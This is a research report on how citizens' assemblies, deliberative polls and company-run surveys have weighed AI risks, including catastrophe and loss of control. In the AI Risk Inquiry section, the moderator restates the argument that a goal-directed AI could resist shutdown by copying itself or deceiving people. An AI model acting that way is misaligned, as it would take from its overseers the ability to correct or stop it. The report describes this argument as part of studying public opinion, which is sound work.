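One of the 15 clauses in the final policy on war requires AI assistants to refuse to share information on "weapons manufacturing, creating explosives, killing people, or combat tactics" if someone could use it to hurt people. It had 90 per cent support. Only the clauses on privacy, misinformation and regular updates scored higher, and chance could explain the difference for the last two. GPT-4 drafted the clauses and experts revised them, so the result is good evidence that people approve of such a refusal, but not that they thought of it themselves. The clause also covers any weapon, so supporters may have had pipe bombs in mind rather than engineered viruses.

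Under another clause of the same policy, which had 77 per cent support, assistants should not withhold relevant information about historical conflicts. A question about how American scientists built the first atomic bombs falls under both clauses, and it isn't obvious which should take precedence. The public's view on this trade-off would be most useful in catastrophic cases, but participants voted on the clauses one at a time, so most people could support both without choosing between them.

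OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that every session of Collective Dialogues included a small group who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop assistants from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. A refusal can therefore have strong support while a minority opposes it on principle. Konya and colleagues warn that their process only works for issues the public can learn about reasonably quickly. Whether a chatbot should help build weapons is probably such an issue, but loss of control is harder to teach in one session.

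The other project was Recursive Public, which vTaiwan and Chatham House proposed before the Bletchley summit. According to mySociety's *Learnings from Recursive Public* (2024), its questions included "What should be top of the agenda as humanity develops and deploys artificial intelligence?" This is far more open than a question about medical advice, and someone who feared an AI catastrophe could easily say so. But Civic Tech Field Guide's *Recursive Public* (2023) describes it as an experiment with AI specialists and policymakers as well as the general public. If many participants had put catastrophe at the top, that might have reflected the specialists' views rather than the public's.

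Recruitment also affects what the grants can show about public fear. Some teams told OpenAI that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. Konya and colleagues also found that their samples were more excited about the future of AI and less concerned than the general population. This optimism probably made participants less likely to mention catastrophe. But it makes the 90 per cent support for refusing to help with weapons more striking, because OpenAI reports that optimists tended to be more enthusiastic about what AI models do.

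OpenAI did not promise to adopt any of the results. When it summed up the programme in January 2024, it announced a new "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers to build public input into its models.

### Ranking answers against OpenAI's rulebook

The collective alignment survey of August 2025 compared public views with the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. About a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices, but did not review the Spec itself. OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by how well they followed the Spec.

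On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI probably counted how often the two put a pair of answers in the same order. In that case, random rankings would agree 50 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent means agreement on nearly five of the six possible pairs. But OpenAI had trained the model with data on human preferences, which may have made its rankings more like the participants' than the Spec alone would justify.

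Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Weapons and loss of control appear in neither group, but this doesn't mean that people were satisfied with the Spec's rules on them. OpenAI selected prompts for which the best answer may be a matter of opinion, and few people would think this is true of a request for nerve gas instructions. Selecting prompts this way makes sense for finding disagreements, but it tends to leave out requests that could lead to mass death. OpenAI has published the data, so other researchers can check how many prompts concern weapons or loss of control.

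OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposals for changing the Spec. A researcher wrote some of them after reading participants' answers, and a reasoning model generated others. The researcher noticed subtler points that the automated method missed, such as how participants would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The company adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. It did not check with participants that the proposals matched what they had meant.

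OpenAI's internal reviewers considered participants' preferences alongside the company's safety policy, product plans and dangers that don't show up in a single conversation, such as political persuasion aimed at huge numbers of people. OpenAI also points out that participants could judge erotica without thinking about children's safety or emotional dependence. These are fair reasons not to adopt every majority preference and to let participants discuss such effects before answering. OpenAI says that future surveys need more context and more time for deliberation.

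The public had the least influence over the rules that matter most for preventing catastrophe. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher up in the Spec's hierarchy, especially at the platform level. Users and developers can't override platform-level rules, so a ban on helping with weapons of mass destruction naturally belongs there. There is a good case for not letting a survey change such a ban, because ranking chatbot answers doesn't qualify anyone to judge how dangerous laboratory instructions are. But resisting changes also makes it harder for people who want stricter rules to get them.

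OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that collective alignment and similar mechanisms help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used". Control here means having a say. The survey was not designed to find out whether people fear that AI systems will escape human control, or what they would want OpenAI to do about it.

### What a rule for answers can't express

Anthropic's pilot, OpenAI's survey and most of the grant teams asked how a model should answer. In this format, someone who fears AI-made pandemics can say that a chatbot should refuse to help with pathogens, but not that nobody should build a model with that knowledge or that developers should wait until they have better safeguards. A participant who wants to halt frontier development and one who wants to speed it up can both vote for "The AI shouldn't act in a way that might threaten humanity", so a vote for that statement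 doesn't show which of the two someone wants.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge part of this limit. They say their method doesn't cover decisions about a company's organisation or governance, and that it could do harm by distracting from public input into those decisions. Their moderation rules reinforced the limit by removing statements that a change to the constitution couldn't carry out. The rules removed "The AI should report illegal activity" and would also have removed a demand to pause training.

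The focus on rules came partly from the companies. Moats and Ganguly point out that most of the grant teams asked participants for solutions rather than problems or concerns, and one team said that OpenAI preferred principles about what an AI should or should not do. Online voting doesn't require this focus, since people can vote on fears or experiences as easily as on rules.

Moats and Ganguly tried a more open approach with a small group of teachers in Kolkata, who used ChatGPT to write quiz questions and then discussed what problems it might cause. The researchers had expected complaints about Western examples, but the teachers didn't mind a question with a fox in it. One teacher worried instead that if schools across the country used the same tool, pupils would learn to predict the questions. This problem is far from catastrophic, and one informal group can't show what the public fears,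 but rules for the chatbot's answers probably wouldn't have covered it. Moats and Ganguly argue that open discussion also lets people conclude that they don't need AI at all.

Rules about a model's answers also cover less of what it does than they used to. One of Anthropic's 2023 principles favoured responses that didn't imply the model could "take actions in the world other than writing a response", which suited a chatbot that only produced text. AI agents now run programs and make purchases, so a constitution for an agent needs rules about what the agent may do, when it must stop and who can switch it off. None of the public's 75 principles covers who can switch a model off, and participants who thought they were writing rules for a chatbot had little reason to bring it up.

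A developer could use the same voting method to write rules for the company instead of the model. Participants on Polis could vote on statements such as "Anthropic should not release a model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon", or on how sure the company must be that a model can't do this before releasing it. The results would be harder to put into practice than a new principle for a chatbot, because they would limit what the company can sell and when. They would also show much more about what the public wants done about catastrophic risk.

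## Citizens' assemblies on AI in 2025 and 2026

Citizens' assemblies usually address a government, so their members, unlike people who voted on rules for a chatbot, can ask for a tax, a ban or a new public authority. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland did so at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne. In spring 2026, residents of Snohomish County in Washington State met to advise their county government on its use of AI. This section also covers a Belgian panel from 2024 because it discussed war, monopolies and global agreements.

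### Four days in Lausanne

The EPFL AI Center organised the Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva, and Demoscan, an association that specialises in sortition, designed and ran it. To select members, the organisers sent letters to 7,000 random addresses supplied by the Federal Statistical Office, inviting people to answer a survey about AI. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 people answered, and 177 of them were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew the 40 members from these volunteers by a lottery weighted for age, sex, education and political position.

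The volunteers came from only 2.5 per cent of the addresses. They were more likely than other respondents to have a degree and less likely to be on the political right. The weighting more than corrected the difference in education, as 37.5 per cent of the members had a degree, compared with 44 per cent of all respondents. But it didn't account for how people felt about AI, so nothing ensured that the 40 members were as worried as the 734 respondents.

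Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, gave the opening talk, which covered the history of AI, how it works, what data, computing power and energy it needs, and Swiss projects. Two members of the national parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, then discussed regulation, data security and digital sovereignty (a country's control over the technology it depends on). On the second day, Salathé and Olga Baranova of CH++, an association that works on technology and politics, spoke about the transition to a society with AI. The final report doesn't mention a session on AI-aided weapons or on systems that escape control.

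Members discussed their hopes and concerns in small groups, and a preference vote at the end of the first weekend narrowed the subjects to eight clusters of issues. On the third day they merged some of these, dropped one as a separate theme and kept five. Five working groups took one issue each and drafted proposals, some for society at large and some for policymakers. The whole assembly debated the drafts on the last day and voted where it had to choose between them. The report gives no vote counts and doesn't name the dropped theme.

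The assembly counts 20 proposals, although the English translation of the report numbers only 19. The main ones are:

- **The role of the state:** a new federal office for AI, lasting public funding for research, and a role for citizens and experts in checking how the national strategy is working.
- **Access and education:** AI education for all ages, help for people who become dependent on AI, and more money for sport, culture and other activities that bring people together.
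- **Work:** a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, money for retraining, and unemployment insurance that takes AI into account.
- **Traceability:** a label for work made by humans, and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work.
- **Responsible practices:** new legislation with an independent audit body, a federal task force against AI-aided cybercrime, and courses on scams and data protection.

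One of these, the proposal on research funding, would benefit the organiser. It names as possible recipients EPFL and Apertus, an open Swiss language model that EPFL helped to build. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and Swiss people may well want to fund universities without any prompting, since 57 per cent of survey respondents had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies. Still, few readers would accept the result without question if a Meta poll had recommended more money for Meta's models after two talks by a Meta executive.

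### A common fear with no proposal of its own

The survey asked respondents how concerned they were about six possible problems. The table shows the share who were very or extremely concerned about each problem, and the part of the assembly's text that comes closest to addressing it.

| Possible problem | Concerned, % | Closest response from the assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as hacking and cyberattacks | 81 | Task force against cybercrime |
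| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77 | Label for human-made work |
| Loss of privacy | 65 | Legislation, audits and courses on data protection |
| AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable | 63 | No proposal, but a sentence in the preamble |
| Job losses | 59 | Levy on providers, retraining, unemployment insurance |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50 | Legislation and audits |

Nearly two thirds of respondents were seriously concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, about as many as were worried about privacy. The executive summary lists malicious use, deepfakes, privacy and jobs but omits this concern, although it ranked between privacy and jobs. The organisers' online article on the results, EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, also omits it from its list of fears.

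Like the risk ranking for OpenAI, a later question made respondents choose, allowing them at most two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Data protection came first, picked by 68 per cent of respondents. Ethical guidelines and transparency got 41 per cent, and preventing "uncontrolled or dangerous AI" got 40 per cent, a figure the article does report. Preventing unemployment and supporting workers received 9.1 per cent of all answers, or about 17 per cent of respondents. Fears about jobs and about uncontrollable AI were almost equally common, but when people had to choose, more than twice as many picked preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI as picked preventing unemployment and supporting workers.

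This is better evidence of public concern about loss of control than the Stanford polls, which had no question about it. But the organisers supplied the phrase "too powerful or uncontrollable", and someone who ticked it may have been thinking of a system that escapes its developers, companies that no government can restrain, or chatbots turning up everywhere. The wording doesn't mention mass death. Only about one in ten people answered the survey, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject put off some people who knew little about AI.

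The assembly almost reversed the priorities. It made work one of its five issues, with four proposals, but made no proposals on control over AI. The preamble, which the organisers compiled from members' spontaneous remarks at the end, comes closest to addressing control. Under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", members call for limits on "the autonomous decision-making capacity of AI systems" and for a relationship of control rather than dependence. Taken literally, a limit on autonomy goes further than any of the proposals, because it would restrict what developers may build.

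Members probably meant something milder, because the rest of the preamble is about young people becoming dependent on AI, the freedom not to use it, and the importance of keeping human friends. These concerns are close to passive loss of control. In the EPFL article, the demand is milder still. It is that AI should not make decisions autonomously "in ways that weaken individual choice or create dependency", a qualification that does not appear in the preamble.

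The preamble says that AI is developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". Members wanted politicians to act faster and didn't ask developers to slow down. They made no proposal on military AI, though they wanted the federal office to respect Swiss values such as neutrality and peace. They also proposed nothing directly against the concentration of power in a few companies, although public funding for an open Swiss model would reduce the country's dependence on them. The task force on cybercrime is relevant to a frontier risk, since an AI-aided cyberattack could be catastrophic, but the proposals around it deal with scams and safe internet use.

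These results do not show that deliberation reduced members' fear. Members reported a more favourable view of AI at the end, and the average change was statistically significant, but there was no control group and, as in the Stanford polls, the measure covered AI in general. The theme that members dropped on the third day may have been about control. Members may also have been less worried than other respondents to begin with. The organisers could check this, because all 40 members had answered the survey before the assembly. Publishing those answers next to the proposals would show whether members did not have the fear or it was left out during drafting.

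### What a county could ask about

The Snohomish County assembly had a much narrower subject. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, its question was "How should your local government use AI?", and organisers posted 15,000 letters to find 40 members. The county council supported the assembly because journalists had found that city officials in the area were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. Civic Genius, a non-profit, ran the discussions over three weekends in May and June 2026 and paid each member $500.

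Fewer people took part than the organisers had planned. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, which announces a later event about the assembly, still gives the number as 40, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by reporters who attended, puts it at 29. One of the votes supports the lower number. A recommendation needed 80 per cent to pass, and one that the county should not use AI to replace an entire department or type of job got 79 per cent, which matches 23 votes out of 29 but no number of votes out of 40. If all 29 members voted, the recommendation failed by one vote.

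Members passed 35 of more than 50 recommendations. They wanted humans to make all final decisions, and staff to disclose when they use AI to answer an email. They also said residents should know whenever they are dealing with an AI system, and should have legal recourse if their data leaks. They recommended a new oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees, which would classify each of the county's systems by risk and decide how to audit it.

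The remit worked well for the AI that the county already had. Members went through a list of its tools, including licence-plate cameras and software that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. They worried that AI might replace the operators altogether, and in one exercise they acted out a call about a heart attack to an automated operator that failed to recognise how serious it was. They also argued about when the county should switch a system off. One group proposed doing so if an audit found an error rate above 15 per cent, while others preferred 5 per cent. Frontier AI requires the same kind of judgement about how much risk is acceptable before somebody has to stop. Members who had known little about AI a few weeks earlier could debate that question once they had a concrete case.

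But the question covered only AI that the county uses, not AI that others might use against its residents. An AI-aided epidemic or an attack on the power grid would involve the county's emergency services, but neither has much to do with how officials should use chatbots. The question also assumed that the county would use AI, so the discussions were not set up to decide whether it should. One member, Hillary Moralez, told reporters that she had come hoping to "basically just stop everything" and now understood that this was "completely not an option". She also said the discussions had helped her understand other people's views.

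The dispute over data centres shows how the facilitators enforced the remit. Jessica Rhodes, another member, complained that they were "very dismissive" whenever someone raised the environmental effects of AI, and steered the group back to the topic. Jillian Youngblood, the director of Civic Genius, defended this in an interview with Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*, saying that the council needed guidance on a specific question. She also told KNKX that facilitators had to concentrate on what the county controls directly. But the county does control where data centres go, and in June 2026 the same council paused their development for at least six months, as Richmond reported in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium* (2026).

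Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix. So members who cared enough about an excluded subject could get it into the final report. Nobody seems to have done the same for catastrophic risk. This is only slightly better evidence of members' priorities than the subject's absence from the Stanford polls, because data centres came up in the talks and exercises, while someone worried about engineered viruses would have had to raise the subject without that prompt.

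### Belgium's panel on war, monopolies and treaties

The Belgian government gave its panel a wider brief. As part of its presidency of the Council of the European Union, it asked 60 people, chosen by lot from 1,170 volunteers, for their view on the development of AI in Europe, its risks and opportunities, and what European governments and companies should focus on for the next five years. The panel met over three weekends between February and April 2024 and chose its own themes, which included defence and security. The Belgian presidency published the panel's conclusions in *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024).

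Members insisted that humans must bear ultimate responsibility for what machines do in war, but they accepted that a machine could make a decision as long as humans took part in the input phase and controlled the data it used. That condition doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Members also thought AI might hit targets more accurately, and that a system without emotions might sometimes choose to stay out of a conflict. These views offer little support for a ban on autonomous weapons, but the panel did discuss the subject, which most of the other exercises did not.

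Members called AI monopolies a danger to democracy because a few mostly non-European companies could block services or information. They proposed that several European companies grow and compete. That would spread power more widely, but it could also increase catastrophic risk, because more competitors can make it harder for any of them to slow down.

They also wanted global agreements on AI, and pointed to those on nuclear weapons, climate and landmines. Members of the People's Panel in London had liked similar comparisons. The Belgians wanted the agreements to set basic rules for AI in armed conflict, limit AI's climate impact and stop the digital divide from growing. A group of willing countries could start, as happened with landmines. But members worried that agreements might slow European AI to the advantage of other powers, and asked for a balance between promoting European values and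 developing AI rapidly. They wrote that Europe risks "losing control", by which they meant control over which AI products get developed, and did not discuss AI systems that escape human control.

In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026), who sat in on all three weekends, argue that this outcome was built into the process. In their view, the questions were framed as if AI development were inevitable, so members could not contest it, and organisers kept stressing that Europe was lagging behind the United States and China. They conclude that the panel lent public legitimacy to existing European policy, which technology companies had helped to shape. The organisers say that members set the direction themselves. Both accounts can be true, because people can choose their themes freely even when the question they are given determines what they do with those themes.

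The critique doesn't explain everything, since members openly disagreed with the EU's AI Act on deepfakes. They were surprised that the law treats deepfakes as a low risk and wanted them in the high-risk category. However, Petit and Oleart report that most experts spoke positively about AI, with deepfakes the notable exception. The panel therefore disagreed most sharply with official policy on the subject experts had warned it about. One case can't prove that the warning caused the demand, but it is a reason to be careful about treating the panel's silence on loss of control as a considered judgement.

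Members' worry about AI fell from 3.5 to 2.8 out of 5 during the panel, and their trust in it rose from 2.6 to 3.8. Their agreement that AI threatens employment fell further, from 2.9 to 1.5, but the first of their nine key messages was still that AI should help workers without replacing them. This panel also had no control group.

### Different organisers, different demands

Participants in the public and academic exercises agreed with those in the company-sponsored ones on disclosure. Nine in ten Swiss respondents thought AI systems should always tell users they are dealing with a machine, the Snohomish members wanted the same from their county, and participants in Meta's polls had favoured it in every country. All of these groups also preferred to keep a human in charge of important decisions.

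The clearest differences concern taxes on AI companies and powers over them. The Swiss assembly wanted to tax companies for the jobs their AI destroys and to create a body to audit them. The Belgian panel suggested that Europe should be able to force companies to withdraw AI systems that break its rules. Meta's polls included no such proposals, so the contrast doesn't show that participants would have opposed them.

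Public organisers have interests too, and the conclusions tend to fall within each organiser's field. Meta learnt how people want its assistants to behave. A university heard that research needs more funding, a government holding the EU presidency heard that Europe should invest and lead, and a county got advice on county services. Members may sincerely hold these views, but none of these organisers worked mainly on preventing AI catastrophes, and none of the exercises produced a proposal devoted to preventing them.

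Sponsorship also can't fully explain why people leave these events more favourable to AI. Participants in the Stanford polls did, but so did members in Switzerland and Belgium, where no company was in charge. Hearing mostly about useful applications from people who work on them could have this effect, whoever pays for the event.

Ireland may provide a broader test. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee on AI recommended a national citizens' assembly. According to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it would consider how the country should deal with the transformation AI will bring. That question is broad enough to include engineered pathogens and loss of control as well as schools and hospitals, if someone briefs the members on them.

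## What people concluded when catastrophic risk was the question

Catastrophe was at most one subject among many in the exercises described so far, but two recent ones made it the main question. In March 2026, researchers surveyed the audience at a public Harvard University event before and after a talk on human extinction. A peace organisation spent five weeks on the risks of AI with a small group of members and published their recommendations in February 2026. Both groups took the danger seriously, but they consisted of people who had chosen to spend their free time on it.

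### An hour on extinction at Harvard

About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that works on the dangers of very capable AI. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a conversation for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments beforehand. One was that language models might be easier to make safe than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better.

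Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of the 89 people who completed an anonymous survey both before and after. The main speaker therefore helped to measure the effect of his own talk. The survey had three main questions:

1. How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the species, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded? (Seven ranges, from under 5 per cent to above 95 per cent.)
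2. How confident are you in that answer? (Five points.)
3. Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war? (Five points, from strongly disagree to strongly agree.)

Because of the assumption in the first question, someone who expects governments to step in could answer 70 per cent and still think the real chance of disaster is much lower.

| Measure | Before | After |
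|---|---|---|
| Median probability, % | 50 | 70 |
| Mean probability, % | 50.5 | 56.9 |
| Share who put it at 40% or higher, % | 57 | 65 |
| Mean confidence, from 1 to 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Share very or completely confident, % | 17 | 28 |
| Agree it should be a global priority, % | 93 | 96 |
| Strongly agree, % | 73 | 85 |

The rise in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median could only stay at 50 or jump to the next midpoint. The mean rose by about 6 points. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range as before, 29 chose a higher one, and 6 chose a lower one.

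The people who moved up were mostly those who knew less about the subject. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Had heard about the arguments | People | Up, % | Same, % | Down, % | Mean shift, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 40 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 52 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 75 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 80 | 20 | −4 |

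Nine of the 15 people who had heard a little changed their answer, all upwards. If each had been equally likely to move either way, the chance of all nine moving up would have been 1 in 512. The fall among experts comes from two people, who would both move down by luck a quarter of the time. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better placed to engage with the counterarguments, but the fall may be due to chance. The experts were also self-described.

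Before the event, people gave similar estimates regardless of how much they had heard. Afterwards, those who had heard less gave higher estimates than those who had heard more. But the survey asked about prior familiarity only at the end, so some of this pattern may well come from people who had just heard many surprising arguments and decided that they had known only "a little" before.

Newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.80 points compared with 0.30 for the whole sample. People whose estimates rose tended to become more confident too, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that these people had updated their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker would produce the same pattern even with unsound arguments, and these people became more confident after only an hour about a question that divides specialists.

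### What the Harvard figures can and can't tell us

The audience's views can't show how worried the public is. Before anyone had spoken, 93 per cent of the audience agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording. Four in five audience members had already heard at least a moderate amount about the subject. The size of the shift can't be generalised to the public either. A random sample would include more people new to the subject, who moved most at Harvard, but also more people who would never have gone to such a talk and might resist its argument.

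The study also had no control group. This matters less here than in a deliberative poll, because little news breaks in an hour, but some of the shift could still come from answering the same questions twice. Kestin and Soares could have checked this by taking the people who wanted to attend and giving a random half of them a lecture on something else.

A control group would not remove the effect of social pressure, because only the people in the hall would feel it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some attendees may have felt they ought to report a higher risk after the talk. Anonymity helps, but another survey a month later would be a better check. Also, 40 of the 129 people who answered the first survey have no matching second one, and if they were the least persuaded by the talk, the published shift is too large.

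At the People's Panel in London, scientists explained the limits of AI and some members left less afraid. In Belgium, most of the experts spoke positively about AI and members' worry fell. At Harvard, the main speaker argued that advanced AI threatens everyone's life, and estimates of the risk rose. Each time, opinion moved towards what people had just heard. Arguments are supposed to change minds, but a change in either direction is weak evidence about what people would think after hearing both sides at equal length. It would be most useful to repeat the Harvard event with a sceptic as the main speaker.

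### The AI Risk Inquiry

The members of the AI Risk Inquiry had to say what should be done, which the Harvard audience was not asked. Project Save the World, a Canadian peace organisation, ran the inquiry over five weeks from late October 2025. Members discussed AI once a week and promised to study articles and videos between sessions.

Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains a transcript of the last session, the only public one. Fifteen people had paid to register, and eight took part in that session. The organisers say they could not use sortition, but they describe the group as quite diverse. It was diverse by nationality, with three Russian emigrants, two Californians, an Australian, an Indian and a Canadian. They included an interpreter, a former energy executive, a wildlife naturalist, a specialist in wild cat behaviour and an engineer who had walked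 across 51 countries to promote peace. One member called the others the biggest intellectuals he had ever met, which suggests that the group was not representative of the general public.

Metta Spencer, the moderator, began by asking whether AI poses a serious threat to humanity, beyond the known problems of the internet. All eight agreed in some form that it does. Alexey Prokhorenko, the interpreter, said that even a risk of 2 or 5 per cent would be unacceptable. Marilyn Krieger, the cat specialist, thought the danger depended on how people design and use AI, and Bill Leikam, the naturalist, wanted to be cautious without rejecting all of it.

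Spencer introduced loss of control as "the biggest Biggie of all" and explained the usual argument that it could happen. An AI system with a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. It might therefore copy itself or deceive people, even if it wishes them no harm. Spencer said she wasn't arguing for this position, but she named several prominent researchers who accept its logic, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and none who reject it.

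Members then disagreed about whether to pause AI development. Rose Dyson, a Canadian scholar of media violence, felt their recommendations could not work without a pause. Prokhorenko thought one might be needed, and Nitin Sonawane, the engineer, wanted to look again at how to achieve one. Konstantin Samoilov, the energy executive, called a pause useless, because demand for better models is so great that "bad guys" would carry on in secret. Brian von Herzen, who runs a climate foundation, doubted that Chinese companies would stop. Krieger didn't know whether a pause was possible and preferred restrictions before release.

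The objections were about whether a pause would work, and nobody said it would be bad if everyone observed it. The discussion also covered verification, one of the main practical problems with any pause. Von Herzen had argued earlier that cheating is much harder to detect with AI than with nuclear weapons, but later suggested that satellites could spot the heat from the huge data centres that train models. Heat alone wouldn't show whether a data centre was training a new model or running an old one.

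### Where severe risks stand in the recommendations

After the last session, a committee was to turn the discussion into a document. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) lists nine points, which members recommended by consensus. In shortened form:

1. **Energy and natural resources:** pass laws now to stop data centres from interfering with the basic needs of communities and ecosystems.
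2. **Unemployment:** deal vigorously with the economic effects as they arise.
3. **Decentralised governance:** avoid concentrating power in a few hands, but guard against dangerous misuse.
4. **Deceptive content:** require posts to show where they came from, and make it obvious when people are dealing with AI.
5. **Open weights:** no agreed position on whether developers should publish the numbers that make up a trained model, which lets anyone run it.
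6. **AI agency and human safety:** design AI so that its basic goals put human wellbeing first.
7. **International regulation:** turn proposed "red lines" for AI into law, with monitoring and penalties.
8. **Representative governance:** create a global citizens' assembly on AI.
9. **Funding and fairness:** choose its members by sortition and give them accurate information and enough time.

Loss of control comes sixth on the list, behind energy and unemployment, but that doesn't necessarily make it a low priority. The document doesn't describe the list as a ranking, and the last session explains the order more simply. Spencer asked about jobs, concentrated power, deepfakes and loss of control, in that order, and the list follows the same order. She had no question about energy. Dyson brought it up in the middle of the discussion about loss of control, and Spencer replied that she should have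 included it at the beginning, which is where the committee put it on the list.

The points' demands are a better guide to priorities than their length. The sixth is the longest of the nine, but it mainly calls for "more attention" to safe design. It describes Hinton's hope for AI with a maternal instinct towards people, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for AI that keeps deferring to human preferences and avoids irreversible actions. The point on energy is shorter but firmer, because it calls for legislation now. The point on unemployment is the weakest of the three. Members had argued about retraining and a basic income, but neither is in the text.

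The need for consensus probably explains much of this, because a few firm objectors can keep a proposal out or soften it. Members dropped the basic income and did not call for a pause. They would "ideally" pause development until safer designs are possible, but they considered this unrealistic "for practical and economic reasons", given how fast people are already putting AI to use. A vote with published numbers would have shown how many of them wanted to call for a pause anyway.

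Two other points deal with severe risks. On open weights, some members wanted to spread control over AI more widely, while others feared that individuals could use published models to manipulate dangerous viruses. The group cared about both concerns, and the document does not resolve the conflict between them. The seventh point could do more to prevent a catastrophe than the sixth because it calls for enforcement, but members admitted that it was still unclear what the proposed red lines would forbid.

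Spencer's influence is easiest to see in the eighth point. She told the group that she had proposed a global assembly of 300 or 400 people chosen by lottery. Companies would need its approval before doing anything with AI that might threaten humanity. She added that, as moderator, she should not be putting this forward. Several members welcomed the idea, and it went into the recommendations, though without the veto over companies.

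Eight people who paid to discuss global threats can't represent the public, and their moderator had strong views. But in this inquiry, non-specialists accepted that AI might destroy humanity, had five weeks to think about it, and still didn't demand a halt.

### No randomly selected body has published an answer

As of early December 2026, no randomly selected panel, assembly or deliberative poll appears to have published conclusions on superintelligence, a pause or loss of control as its set question. The Swiss assembly's members were chosen by lottery, but its subject was AI in general. In July 2026, 400 first-time voters, selected to reflect the diversity of the United States, met in Washington for four days to discuss AI, immigration, foreign policy, democracy and elections. The Hoover Institution, one of the organisers, describes in its account how participants learned to talk across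 political differences, but not what they concluded about AI.

Much of this work is still at the planning stage. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring citizen deliberation into international AI governance, was still designing its community assemblies in September 2026. Its interim secretariat is Connected by Data, which ran the People's Panel. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, proposes that AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should never be allowed to do, as a fast first step towards a global citizens' assembly. A month later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, called for an assembly on the pace of AI development, independent of AI companies and national governments.

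The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, reports that 64 per cent of American adults in an ordinary poll wanted an immediate one until developers can prove advanced AI safe. But those respondents hadn't deliberated about how to enforce a pause in China, or which medical advances it might delay. In the AI Risk Inquiry, enforcement was the main objection, and because of it participants wished for a pause rather than recommending one. A random sample might react the same way after deliberating, or might decide, like Dyson, that nothing else will work without a pause.

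## How the public's priorities compared with the experts'

The best current benchmark for expert opinion is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), in which 272 specialists rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, a survey in several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The first round ran in September. The experts saw charts of everyone's ratings, along with the comments, in October and an updated set in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

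The experts had therefore exchanged arguments, though only in writing, before they gave their final ratings, unlike the 1,000 Americans who ranked risks for OpenAI.

### How the experts rated the risks

The 24 risks range from biased decisions and scams to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated each risk in their own field by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. The research group MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, defines the levels for ten kinds of harm, two of which appear here.

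| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over a million deaths | Over $100 billion |

The severity score is the average level, weighted by probability (P):

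severity = 1 × P(negligible) + 2 × P(minor) + 3 × P(substantial) + 4 × P(severe) + 5 × P(catastrophic)

In the example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert assigns 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 per cent to the five levels, which produces a score of 2.55.

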